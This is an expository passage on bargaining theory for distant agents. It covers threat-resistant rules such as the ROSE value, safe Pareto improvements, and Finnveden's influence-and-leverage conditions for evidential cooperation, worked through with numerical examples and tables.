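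An agent that refuses every offer below its fair share loses the whole deal whenever the other side has a slightly different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests accepting an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose a fair split gives each side 50, and the proposer asks to keep 60. If the responder accepts a little under 5/6 of the time, the proposer averages a little under 50, which is less than it would get by offering an equal split. In general, the probability must be just below the proposer's fair share divided by the amount it asks to keep. The table gives the limiting values.

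| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33.3 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 | 16.7 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 5.6 |

If the proposer believes that 60 is fair, the two still make a deal about five times in six. Distant agents never receive an offer, so each would have to apply the rule to the terms it predicts and carry out its side of the deal with the resulting probability.

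A much weaker party can follow this rule as well as a strong one, since refusing uses no resources and the calculation is short. Suppose Alice has 1,000 units and Bob has half a unit, so that her gain under the Nash solution is 0.13. If she insists on terms that give her 0.20 and leave him 0.10, he should accept a little less than 65 per cent of the time. Her wealth does not enter the calculation. The policy is simple, so it should also be easy for her to predict.

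But the rule protects Bob only if Alice needs his agreement. It does nothing against an agent that can take what it wants or that will punish him for refusing. It also doesn't deter a proposer that never considered his response, such as the short program, which still demands 90. A responder that follows the rule averages 5.6 against that program, while giving in would have earned it 10. The loss is worthwhile only if enough potential proposers predict the response and ask for less because of it.

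### The ROSE value

Treutlein suggests that work on threat-resistant bargaining could help with the problem of the disagreement point. He mentions the ROSE value, which a writer known as Diffractor proposed in 2022. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. A coin toss gives one player the initiative.
2. That player chooses a move, on the assumption that the other will reply with whatever is best for itself. It then pays the other just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest.
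3. The second player guarantees the first the most it could get in this way. In return, both switch to the pair of moves with the highest total of all, and the second player keeps what is left.
4. Each player's ROSE value is its average over the two possible results of the coin toss.

Suppose a factory sits upstream of a village, and the village can do nothing except pay the factory. The factory can run normally, which is worth 10 to the factory and 0 to the village, run cleanly, which is worth 8 and 6, or dump poison, which is worth 9 and −20. Running cleanly gives the highest total, 14, and the following rules divide that total differently.

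| Rule | Factory | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution if the factory would otherwise run normally | 12 | 2 |
| Nash solution from the threat point | 21.5 | −7.5 |
| ROSE value | 10 | 4 |

If the village has the initiative, it pays the factory 2 to run cleanly, which leaves the factory with the 10 it could have had anyway. If the factory has the initiative, dumping poison does not help it. Their total would be −11, but the village would have −20 whether or not it cooperated, so the factory could extract only the difference, 9, which is less than the 10 it gets by running normally.

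Diffractor proved that no player's ROSE value is below what it could secure for itself. Diffractor also proved that giving every player a button that destroys some of another's payoff doesn't change the ROSE value, however powerful the buttons are. This especially helps weak parties, since they don't need to be able to retaliate. Conditional threats, which harm the victim only if it fails to comply, can still increase the threatener's share. The increase depends on what the threatener stands to gain, not on how much harm it could do.

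Without real payments, the method uses the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate between the players' utilities. It can then produce several answers, and distant agents would need some way to choose the same one. The village also can't make the factory follow the rule. The village gets 4 only if the factory accepts the ROSE value too, or expects the village to ignore its threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

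Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still be able to reduce the harm from a clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever they would have done otherwise. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory but could instead hold a lottery for it, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

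The idea developed from surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent with a surrogate goal also cares about something that doesn't otherwise matter to it. Others can then threaten that goal instead, and carrying out the threat doesn't harm what the agent originally valued.

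Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, derive safe improvements from assumptions about how the same players would behave in different games. For instance, they assume that players ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that players treat two games alike if they differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. From these assumptions, they can show that one game is better for everyone than another without predicting how the players would play either.

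*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses similar assumptions to improve a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve and the column player can also concede.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The column player always does better by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects it to concede. But conceding gives the highest total, and the players can make use of that. They agree that each will first write down "dare" or "swerve" in secret, and that the pair of words will determine what they then do and what they pay each other. If the row player writes "dare" and the column player writes "swerve", the column player concedes and receives a payment of 3. The full agreement gives these payoffs:

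| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| "Dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| "Swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff is half the original one plus 2.5. The players' incentives keep the same proportions, so they should write down what they would have done in the original game. Whatever they write, neither is worse off, and each loses 2 instead of 9 if they clash.

Making a clash less harmful can leave both agents worse off if it changes their incentives. In the demand game, suppose that two agents who both demand 90 get 10 each instead of nothing. Committing is then never worse than staying flexible, so both commit and each gets 10, down from an average of 18 when a clash left them with nothing.

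Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random two-player games with between three and nine actions per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Agreements of this kind that include payments produced larger safe improvements than earlier methods, and did so much more often. The players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays out when they reach a bad result. For example, if the column player can't concede, the contract could pay 24 if both write "dare". An outsider who expects each player to write "dare" one time in six should pay up to two-thirds of a unit for the contract, and the players keep that money. Such contracts can improve almost any game in which the total payoff varies. But agents without contact can't pay each other or sell anything to an outsider.

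DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that come closer to the situation of distant agents, though they assume that each program can read the other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining and a set of outcomes it would accept instead. It works out what outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is wasteful and the two sets overlap, both programs switch to an outcome in the overlap. Otherwise they keep to their defaults.

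DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players are always willing to use programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example this is 1 each, so the two people do at least as well as they would by meeting in slot 3. The main assumption is that neither player expects the other to punish this willingness or bargain harder because of it. The fallback gives the other side no more than its worst efficient outcome, so it should give no one much reason to demand more.

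This guarantee can do very little for a weak party. In the demand game, one efficient outcome gives all 100 units to the other side, so the weak party's guaranteed payoff is 0, the same as after a clash. If a clash also led to a war in which each side lost 50, the guarantee would spare the weak party that loss. Safe improvements protect a weak party against destruction much better than against bad terms, because they leave the parties' bargaining positions largely unchanged.

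A weak reasoner may also have trouble finding safe improvements. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete if the assumptions about play can be arbitrary, so probably no method is efficient in every case. Under natural assumptions like the two above, a series of simple inferences is enough, and a weaker party could check each step of an argument that a stronger one had found. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, earlier reported a similar mix of efficient algorithms and hard problems for three other settings.

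Many games have more than one safe improvement, and the agents have to settle on the same one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in their tests that payments tended to make this choice harder, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other. A weak party cannot lose from any safe improvement, but a stronger party may insist on one that leaves the weak party no better off.

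## Measuring influence, and when a deal is feasible

In most of the bargains so far, the agents' choices were linked closely enough for both to keep their side of the deal, and the difficulty was agreeing on how to divide the gains. With a weaker link, there may be no gains to divide, because an agent with only a slim chance of getting help in return can do better by giving none. How close the link must be depends on how much each agent can help the other. Finnveden (2023), in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives a condition that combines the closeness of the link with how much each agent can help.

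He measures the link by perceived influence, which is how much more probable an agent thinks another's cooperation becomes if it cooperates itself. A's perceived influence over B is:

c_AB = P(B cooperates if A does) − P(B cooperates if A does not)

Both probabilities are A's own estimates, so they can be wrong. If Alice thinks Bob has a 75 per cent chance of cooperating when she cooperates and a 25 per cent chance when she doesn't, her influence over him is 0.5. An agent has an influence of 1 over an exact copy and 0 over a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own. When two players make the same choice with probability q, as in the earlier calculations, each has an influence of 2q − 1. The threshold of 5/7 in Hofstadter's dilemma therefore corresponds to an influence of about 0.43.

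Influence differs from the chance that the other side cooperates. Alice may be certain that Bob will help her, but if he would help whatever she chose, her influence over him is zero and she has no reason to help him in return. Influence also differs from causal power, since Alice can have an influence of 0.5 over someone she could never causally affect. The definition does not include wealth either.

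Alice's skill at predicting Bob doesn't raise her influence either, and can even destroy it, much as the postal worker's forecast did for Oesterheld's player. Bob's skill at predicting Alice, however, can increase her influence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice bears on what is in the closed box only because the predictor is accurate. In a companion essay, *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden excludes such cases by assuming that Alice's choice tells her nothing about what Bob has observed before he chooses, which leaves similarity as the only link between them.

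### Unequal influence

A and B can have different amounts of influence over each other, even if both reason well. Molnar (2026), in *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support*, sets out how large the difference can be when both sides use the same probabilities. If A's cooperation is evidence that B cooperates, then B's cooperation must also be evidence that A does, but one may be much stronger evidence than the other.

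Suppose Alice cooperates half the time, Bob cooperates 10 per cent of the time, and both cooperate 9 per cent of the time. Bob then cooperates in 18 per cent of the cases where Alice does and 2 per cent of those where she doesn't, which gives her an influence of 0.16. Alice cooperates in 90 per cent of the cases where Bob does and about 46 per cent of those where he doesn't, which gives him an influence of 0.44. Molnar's formulas imply that the product of the two influences is the square of the correlation between the choices, so it can never exceed 1. In this example it is about 0.07.

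Differences in what the agents know can create a larger gap. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right. Before choosing, each learns whether that neighbour paid. All three then have a good deal of influence over the neighbour on their left, who hasn't told them anything, and little over the one on their right, whose choice they have probably already seen. (Somebody has to go first, and that agent gets a random message instead.)

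### What counts as the matching action

So far, "cooperate" has meant the same thing for both sides. When agents face different choices, it is harder to say what one agent's action is evidence of, as with the cake owners in Oesterheld's example.

Finnveden's answer is to compare the agents' ways of deciding, since an "action" can include following a particular procedure. Each agent tries to approximate the following:

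1. Consider all the other agents who are trying to decide what to do, and look for joint policies, which recommend an action to each of them.
2. Keep a policy only if the agent expects to do better by following it than by simply pursuing its own values, given its influence over the others.
3. Keep it only if every other agent would expect the same, given the influence that agent thinks it has.
4. From the policies that remain, choose one that is Pareto optimal, divides the gains fairly and is easy for the others to find. If it is not an obvious choice, it should at least still work when the others arrive at slightly different policies.

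Alice and Bob may end up doing very different things even though both have chosen to follow the same procedure. Finnveden expects their choices to follow it to be closely linked. Under the procedure, an agent departs from its own goals only when it expects to gain by doing so. The argument for following the procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular circumstances, so it should appeal to Alice and Bob for the same reason. From here on, c_AB is how much more likely Alice thinks Bob is to follow the procedure, rather than do nothing for her, if she follows it.

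Oesterheld had similarly proposed that agents choose a common compromise utility function. He reasoned that it is easier to see what adopting such a function implies about others than what a particular act implies. In Finnveden's version, the policy also depends on how much influence the agents have. If none of them has any, they all pursue their own values.

The procedure's last step requires a fair division but does not specify which bargaining rule to use. The procedure also assumes that estimates of influence are available, although there is no established method for estimating how closely two decision algorithms are linked (niplav, 2025, *Logical Correlation*).

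### The condition for two agents

Suppose the policy asks Alice to give up l_A so that Bob gains g_B, and asks Bob to give up l_B so that Alice gains g_A. Alice bears her cost for certain. In return, Bob's help becomes more likely by c_AB, which is worth c_AB × g_A to her. So:

- Alice gains if c_AB × g_A > l_A
- Bob gains if c_BA × g_B > l_B

In the simplest case, each agent can pay $1 to give the other $3, and each has an influence of 0.5. By paying, each expects to end up 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents, better off than if it didn't pay. An agent that doesn't pay may still expect to receive something, because the other might pay anyway.

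If the terms suit only one side, changing them may help. Suppose Bob can multiply his help by any positive number k, which multiplies both his cost and Alice's benefit. Alice gains if k is above l_A / (c_AB × g_A), and Bob gains if k is below (c_BA × g_B) / l_B. Some value of k suits them both exactly when the first limit is lower than the second, which means that:

c_AB × c_BA × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1

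The fractions are the two agents' leverages, where an agent's leverage is the benefit it can give the other per unit of utility it gives up. A deal therefore exists exactly when the product of both influences and both leverages exceeds 1. This condition is the same whichever agent can adjust its help. The agents' utilities don't have to be comparable, because measuring Alice's in different units changes g_A and l_A by the same factor.

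Finnveden applies this to a case where Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Her leverage is 5 and his is 1. If each has an influence of 0.5, the product of the leverages and influences is 1.25, which is above 1, so a deal is possible. Alice expects to gain if half of Bob's transfer is more than her $1, so the transfer must be above $2. Bob expects to gain if his transfer is less than half of Alice's $5, so it must be below $2.50. At $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents, and Finnveden suggests that equal gains might be the most natural choice. Nash's rule, applied to the same expected gains, would give a transfer of $2.25.

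If both influences fell to 0.4, Alice would need more than $2.50 and Bob would pay less than $2, so there would be no deal. Strong influence on one side can make up for weak influence on the other. With 0.9 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, a transfer between $1.11 and $1.25 would suit both, although these terms are quite different from the earlier ones. Agents who share probabilities can't have influences whose product is above 1, so they need a combined leverage greater than 1 for a deal. If each has an influence of only 0.1, they need a combined leverage greater than 100.

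The condition does not include how much either side owns. An agent's wealth limits how much help it can give, but a deal of any size may be worthwhile. Wealth can still affect the condition indirectly if it changes leverage, for instance because losing a dollar matters less to a rich agent than to a poor one.

The condition also assumes that the giver's loss and the receiver's gain are the same for each additional unit of help. With diminishing returns, the first bit of help can be worth so much that some deal exists however weak the influence, though it may be tiny. In the earlier example where Alice had 10 units and Bob had 5, the Nash solution had her spend about 1.85 units on his values. If each had an influence of only 0.1, she could spend no more than about 0.002 units without making one of them worse off.

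Both influences must also be positive, because an agent whose help makes the other less likely to help only loses by giving. The product alone doesn't rule this out, since two negative numbers have a positive product. Oesterheld considers negative influence unlikely. It would mean that learning that one agent had cooperated should make us expect fewer of the others to cooperate. It also can't be widespread, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

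With three or more agents, a deal can exist even though no two of them could make one alone. Suppose each agent in Finnveden's circle can pay $1 to give either neighbour $3, and has an influence of 0.5 over the neighbour on the left and none over the one on the right. In every pair, one agent has no influence over the other, so the product of their influences is zero. But if Alice pays the neighbour on her right, this is evidence that the neighbour on her left also pays the agent on their right, who is Alice. She expects to gain 50 cents (0.5 × $3 − $1), and so do the others.

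### Large groups

In Finnveden's next example, Alice wants as many paperclips as possible. In her world a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob, in a distant part of the universe, wants as many staples as possible, and in his world both cost $6. Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, so her leverage is 6. Bob can make one paperclip by giving up one staple, so his is 1. If each has an influence of 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.06, and no deal is possible.

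Suppose that the universe contains huge numbers of paperclip makers in Alice's position and staple makers in Bob's. If Alice follows the procedure, other paperclip makers are more likely to follow it too, and each one that does will make fewer paperclips. Alice cares about paperclips wherever they are, so she has to count these losses, which together are far larger than anything that happens in her own world.

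Let n_A and n_B be the numbers of paperclip makers and staple makers. Let c_AA be the influence that each paperclip maker has over each of the others, and c_BB the same for staple makers. Then:

- Paperclip makers gain if c_AB × n_B × g_A > c_AA × n_A × l_A
- Staple makers gain if c_BA × n_A × g_B > c_BB × n_B × l_B

If one group can adjust how much it gives, the same steps as before lead to:

(c_AB / c_AA) × (c_BA / c_BB) × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1

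Finnveden sets the influence within each group at 0.2, twice the influence between groups. The product is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 6, or 1.5, so a deal is possible even though the influence between any two agents is as weak as before.

The group sizes cancel out because the terms of the deal can be adjusted to offset them. If the groups are equally large, both gain when each staple maker produces between two and three paperclips for every paperclip each paperclip maker gives up. If there are ten times as many staple makers, each needs to produce only a tenth as many, between 0.2 and 0.3.

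The groups have to be large enough that an agent's own sacrifice is a small part of the total. For smaller groups, Finnveden's formula still works if c_AA and c_BB are averages that include each agent's influence over itself, which is 1. With one agent on each side, the formula reduces to the two-agent condition. With the influences in this example, a deal becomes possible once each group has 18 agents.

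Whether a deal is feasible also doesn't depend on the absolute strength of an agent's influence. If every paperclip maker had half as much influence over both groups, it would expect half as much help from staple makers, but it would also lose half as many paperclips elsewhere by following the procedure. It would still need just over two paperclips from each staple maker. Very weak influence can therefore be enough in a large universe. Oesterheld points out that if one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more of them to do so. Under Finnveden's condition, the agent must also consider how many of these share its values.

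A deal can be feasible between two groups even when it isn't between one member of each, because individual differences average out. Suppose that everyone uses the same probabilities and that the members of each group are interchangeable. The product of the first two factors in the condition, c_AB / c_AA and c_BA / c_BB, is then the square of the correlation between the share of paperclip makers who follow the procedure and the share of staple makers who do. In the example, this correlation is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for one paperclip maker and one staple maker.

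A squared correlation can't exceed 1, so large groups also need a combined leverage above 1. Finnveden expected such a limit in all reasonable cases but had not worked out which beliefs would guarantee it. He considered an agent that follows EDT and thinks many AI systems do too, but few civilisations without advanced AI do. This agent might believe it had more influence over the AI systems than over agents like itself. But the AI systems would then doubt their influence over such civilisations, which would lower the other ratio.

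Cooperation becomes very demanding when the ratios are as large as possible. Oesterheld considers agents in similar situations whose choices are all perfectly correlated, and finds that each agent should give its own values no priority and help others whenever it can do more for them than for itself.

Estimates of the real ratios are little more than guesses. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden (2023) compares people who mainly want to create good things in the long-term future with people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses that a person's choice is at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with the other values as about people who share their own. If the ratio were exactly 10 per cent on both sides, a deal would require a combined leverage above 100. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) finds it plausible that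 agents' choices are much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of other agents, which would raise the required leverage.

### Problems with the procedure

Finnveden raises several objections to his own proposal. The calculation for large groups assumes that all the paperclip makers are in Alice's situation and all the staple makers are in Bob's, and that this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on). Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could survive considerable variation and uncertainty, but fair deals would be harder to find.

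Disagreement about the size of the groups could prevent a deal. An agent may take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. Suppose the paperclip makers and the staple makers each think their own group is twice as large as the other. The paperclip makers then need more than four paperclips from each staple maker for each one they give up, and the staple makers will offer fewer than 1.5. Treutlein's condition for gains in a large universe has the same difficulty. It weights what an agent's type gains and gives up by that agent's beliefs about how common each type is, and Treutlein notes that differences in these beliefs can reduce the gains from trade, as a tax would.

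Real agents would also have to guess at each other's beliefs, including what others believe about their own beliefs. Finnveden asks whether an agent that makes an honest but rough attempt at the procedure can treat its attempt as evidence that others carry out a much more advanced version. More sophisticated agents might change the procedure considerably after thinking about it. The weaker party to an unequal bargain would then be relying on its own rough method as evidence about a quite different one.

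Another objection concerns the baseline. The definition of influence compares following the procedure with pursuing one's own values, but an agent could also follow another cooperative procedure that suited it better. Oesterheld faced a similar question when he tried to define equal gains from a compromise. One could compare the compromise with a world where nobody compromises, with what an agent should expect if it defects, or with a compromise among everyone except that agent.

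Finnveden shows why the baseline matters with a game for three players, each of whom has a button:

- Player 1's button takes $1 each from players 1 and 3 and gives player 2 $3.
- Player 2's button takes $1 each from players 2 and 3 and gives player 1 $3.
- Player 3's button takes $1 from player 3 and gives players 1 and 2 $1 each.

The players can also send each other money. The table shows what they would end up with in several cases.

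| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Players 1 and 2 press | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All press, with no payments | $3 | $3 | −$3 |
| All press, then share equally | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| All press, and players 1 and 2 each send player 3 $0.75 | $2.25 | $2.25 | −$1.50 |

Taken literally, the procedure recommends something like equal sharing, because everyone must do better than if nobody cooperated. But players 1 and 2 can get $2 each by leaving player 3 out. The three players can produce only $3 in total, so a deal that gave players 1 and 2 at least $2 each would leave player 3 below zero. Player 1 can argue that it needs only player 2's cooperation, and that player 2 will probably follow a procedure that excludes player 3 if player 1 does. Finnveden thinks players 1 and 2 are more likely to leave player 3 out than to share as his procedure recommends,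 unless the players have wider reasons to treat each other fairly.

More influence would not protect player 3, because players 1 and 2 would prefer the procedure that excludes it even if all three players' choices were perfectly linked. Player 3's best hope may be to accept that players 1 and 2 will press their buttons whatever it does, and to press its own as evidence that they will send it something. All three do better in the last row of the table than when player 3 is left out. Finnveden does not know how to build this reasoning into a general procedure, or whether player 3 would be right to believe that its help is evidence of payment. The usual baseline, in which an agent that refuses to cooperate should expect the others to refuse too, does not work for player 3, because player 3 wants the others to refuse.

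## Whether more influence brings a larger share

Influence can make a deal possible, as Finnveden's condition showed, but in simple cases more influence gets an agent worse terms. An agent with more influence over its partner is willing to help in return for a smaller promise, so it receives a smaller one under the usual bargaining rules.

### Raising one side's influence

The first row below is Finnveden's example, in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5 and Bob can transfer any amount to her. The other rows apply his conditions to different levels of influence. The equal-gain transfer gives both the same expected gain, and the last two columns show what each ends up with at that transfer if both keep to the deal.

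| Alice's influence | Bob's influence | Acceptable transfers | Equal-gain transfer | Nash transfer | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $2.00–2.50 | $2.33 | $2.25 | $1.33 | $2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | $1.11–2.50 | $1.84 | $1.81 | $0.84 | $3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $2.00–4.50 | $3.67 | $3.25 | $2.67 | $1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $1.11–4.50 | $2.89 | $2.81 | $1.89 | $2.11 |

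When Alice's influence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the least she can accept falls from $2 to $1.11, while the most Bob will pay stays at $2.50. Nash's rule picks the midpoint between these limits, so the transfer falls. The equal-gain transfer falls too, and Alice ends up with 49 cents less. When Bob has more influence over Alice, the most he will pay rises, so she gets better terms.

When Bob's influence is 0.5, a deal is possible only if Alice's is above 0.4. Just above that level, Bob has to pay her almost $2.50, the most he would ever pay. The transfer only falls as her influence grows from there.

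Influences of 0.9 and 0.5 are possible even if Alice and Bob agree on every probability. For example, Alice might follow the procedure 10 times in 11, while Bob follows it 9 times in 11 and only when Alice does.

By her own estimate, Alice gains from having more influence. At the equal-gain transfer, her expected gain from paying rises from 17 cents to 66 cents. But this figure compares paying with not paying, so it can rise either because paying becomes better for her or because not paying becomes worse.

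Suppose first that Bob never transfers anything unless Alice pays. Her influence then rises because he becomes more reliable, with the chance that he transfers the money when she pays going from 50 to 90 per cent. Her average result from paying rises from 17 cents to 66, because the greater reliability outweighs the lower price.

Now suppose that Bob always transfers the money when Alice pays, and the probability that he transfers it when she doesn't pay drops from 50 per cent to 10. Her influence therefore rises, but her result from paying falls from $1.33 to 84 cents. Paying looks more attractive only because her average result from not paying falls further, from $1.17 to 18 cents.

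Finnveden notes that the more influence an agent thinks it has, the more willing it will be to accept a policy under which it does little for its own values and others do more for them. The effect is clearest when both sides can adjust how much they help. In an earlier example, an agent that gave x units of help lost x²/2 and the recipient gained x. When two such agents each have an influence of 0.5, each gives 0.5 units under the Nash solution. If A's influence rises to 0.9, A gives 0.74 units (48 per cent more) and B gives 0.61 (22 per cent more). If both keep to the deal, A's net benefit falls from 0.375 to 0.33 and B's rises from 0.375 to 0.55.

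Overestimating her influence can cost Alice money. If she thinks it is 0.9 when it is 0.5, she will accept $1.84, although she needs $2 to break even. Paying leaves her 8 cents worse off on average than not paying. Underestimating her influence could help her, because Bob would have to offer more if he knew that she put it at 0.5.

People who haggle try to get better terms by hiding how much they want a deal. A distant agent can't do that if its partner works out what it really believes. Alice could try to make herself believe that her influence is lower, but that would be evidence that Bob was doing the same. If both acted on the belief that their influence was 0.4, there would be no deal.

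All of this assumes that the rule divides the gains each side expects. Alice and Bob could instead aim for equal results when both keep to the deal. The transfer would then be $3 regardless of their influence, and each would end up with $2. But Bob will pay $3 only if his influence is above 0.6, so the deal fails in the first two rows of the table. Under this rule, influence affects whether the deal is acceptable but not the size of the transfer.

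### The size of the groups

The relative size of the two groups affects what each agent has to do under a deal, but not whether the paperclip and staple makers can make one. If there are ten times as many paperclip makers as staple makers, each staple maker has to produce 20 to 30 paperclips for every one that each paperclip maker gives up, compared with two to three when the groups are the same size.

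However, each member of the smaller group also receives ten times as much. Each paperclip given up results in six staples, so there are now 60 new staples per staple maker instead of six. The exchange rate between the groups as wholes is unchanged, at two to three paperclips received for each one given up.

But the staple makers may not be able to produce that much. Suppose every agent has $144. A staple maker can make 24 items of either kind, and a paperclip maker can make 24 paperclips or 144 staples. The next table gives the Nash solution when each group counts as one party, assuming everyone keeps the deal.

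| | Equal numbers | Ten times as many paperclip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips each paperclip maker gives up | 10 | 1 |
| Paperclips each staple maker produces | 24 | 24 |
| Extra paperclips per paperclip maker | 14 | 1.4 |
| Extra staples per staple maker | 36 | 36 |

The smaller group's resources limit the deal, just as Bob's stock limited his deal with a much richer Alice. Adding more paperclip makers doesn't increase the number of extra paperclips the deal produces. Since paperclip makers care about paperclips wherever they are, none of them has a private share to lose. But the deal matters less to them as their numbers grow, adding 58 per cent to their total when the groups are equal and only 6 per cent when there are ten times as many paperclip makers.

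In large groups, influence over the other group and influence within one's own group have opposite effects on the terms. With equal numbers, if the paperclip makers' influence over staple makers rises from 0.1 to 0.18, the least they can accept falls from 2 paperclips to 1.11. If their influence over one another rises instead, from 0.2 to 0.25, the least they can accept rises to 2.5, because each paperclip maker now expects more of the others to make the same sacrifice. A more closely linked group therefore gets better terms as long as a deal remains possible, but no deal is possible if the paperclip makers' influence over one another is 0.3.

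### Giving one side more weight

If influence and numbers don't improve an agent's terms by themselves, the agents could build them into the bargaining rule. The weighted Nash solution does this by raising each party's gain to a power before multiplying the gains together. With two parties, it maximises (u₁ − d₁)^w × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−w), where w is the first party's weight. Treutlein explains that dropping the anonymity axiom and keeping Nash's other three leaves exactly these rules, one for each choice of positive weights. The three remaining axioms therefore permit unequal weights but don't determine them.

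Weighting the agents by influence would partly reverse the effect on Alice. When her influence is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, she would have 64 per cent of the total weight, which would raise the Nash transfer from $1.81 to $2.00. That is still less than the $2.25 she would get if both influences were 0.5. She would need 82 per cent of the weight to get $2.25.

Alice's influence over Bob is a poor measure of what she contributes to him, which weakens the case for such weights as a reward for contribution. Bob's expected gain from the deal depends on his influence over her and on how much she helps, and the unweighted rule already accounts for both. Influence weights could also reward one side for its views on decision theory, since those views can affect its estimates of influence. Finnveden considers the possibility that paperclip makers and staple makers disagree about decision theory, so that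 one side systematically assigns higher correlations than the other.

The case for giving more weight to more common types is stronger. In 1972, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied bargaining games in which the parties don't know each other's type, and derived a weight for each type equal to its prior probability. Treutlein follows them. With these weights, splitting a type into two identical ones doesn't change the outcome, so paperclip makers can't get a better deal merely because someone listed those with red suns separately from those with yellow suns. Treutlein adds that a more common type will on average occupy more universes, which makes the weights seem fair to an agent that doesn't yet know its type.

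In one example, three-quarters of agents are of one type and a quarter are of another. Without a deal, the common type expects a utility of 0.75 and the rare type 0.25. The Nash solution gives them 0.92 and 0.39 if the types are weighted by their population shares, ¾ and ¼. Equal weights would give them about 0.88 and 0.48. Weighting by population share therefore raises the common type's gain from 0.13 to 0.17 and cuts the rare type's from 0.23 to 0.14.

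Another reason Oesterheld gives for favouring common values is that their holders may otherwise have little incentive to take part. An agent that knows others with the same values have already joined may gain nothing extra by joining too. He suggests making each value system's gains proportional to the resources its holders invest, perhaps using something like the Shapley value, which averages what a party adds to the total over every order in which the parties could join. He also suggests that values that can rarely be promoted should perhaps get extra attention when an opportunity arises, because their holders would otherwise gain little from the compromise.

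Weights could also discourage strong parties from leaving to make a smaller deal, though they may not be enough. In an earlier example of Treutlein's, players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by leaving out player 3, which contributes little, but the Nash solution gave them only 4.33 each. If player 3 has weight w and the other two share the rest equally, the weighted solution gives players 1 and 2 5 − 2w each. With a weight of 10 per cent for player 3, they get 4.8 each. They still do better without player 3 unless its weight is zero, in which case it gains nothing from the deal.

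The main objection to weighting by numbers is that it rewards size. If there are ten times as many paperclip makers and they get ten times the weight, each gives up 0.84 paperclips instead of 1, and the gain per staple maker falls from 36 staples to 26. The amount staple makers expect to gain by following the procedure falls by over 80 per cent, and it approaches zero as the majority grows.

The agents may also disagree about how large each group is. If each group thinks it outnumbers the other two to one, as in the earlier example, each will claim two-thirds of the weight.

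The agents could avoid some of these disputes by settling the weights before they learn their own positions. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each press one of two buttons on a distant cake machine. One button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the other sends 20 per cent more cake to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite preference.

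If the agents give their utilities equal weight in advance, agent 1 gets all the cake if it is strawberry and agent 2 gets it all if it is vanilla. Suppose the first button sends one unit, a unit of the preferred flavour is worth 2 and a unit of the other is worth 1. If both flavours are equally likely, each agent then expects 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each just sends cake to itself. But once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, agent 1 has a reason to ask for new weights, because it will get nothing under this compromise. If both know they will adjust the weights so that each always gets something, each expects only 1.8.

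An agent that discovers it is in the majority is in a similar position to agent 2, while one that discovers it is in the minority may wish it had never agreed to the weights. Oesterheld expects such discoveries to be rare, because an agent would need reliable knowledge of the whole multiverse to revise its weights much. He regards any information that would shift the weights as potentially harmful, and would prefer agents to commit before seeing it.

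### Two ways to represent power

Agents who agree that one side should get more must still decide how to build this into the bargaining rule. They could give that side a larger weight, or keep the ordinary rule and move the disagreement point in its favour. *Distortion through modeling asymmetric bargaining power* (Haake and Streck, 2024) compares the two methods for two parties. It finds that a weak party does better with explicit weights under the Nash solution, but better with a moved disagreement point under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

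In an example from Streck's *Asymmetry, Contestedness and Distortion in Two-Person Bargaining* (2025), the weak party has a quarter of the power. Moving the disagreement point has the same effect as giving that party a weight of about 0.34 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but only about 0.20 under Nash's.

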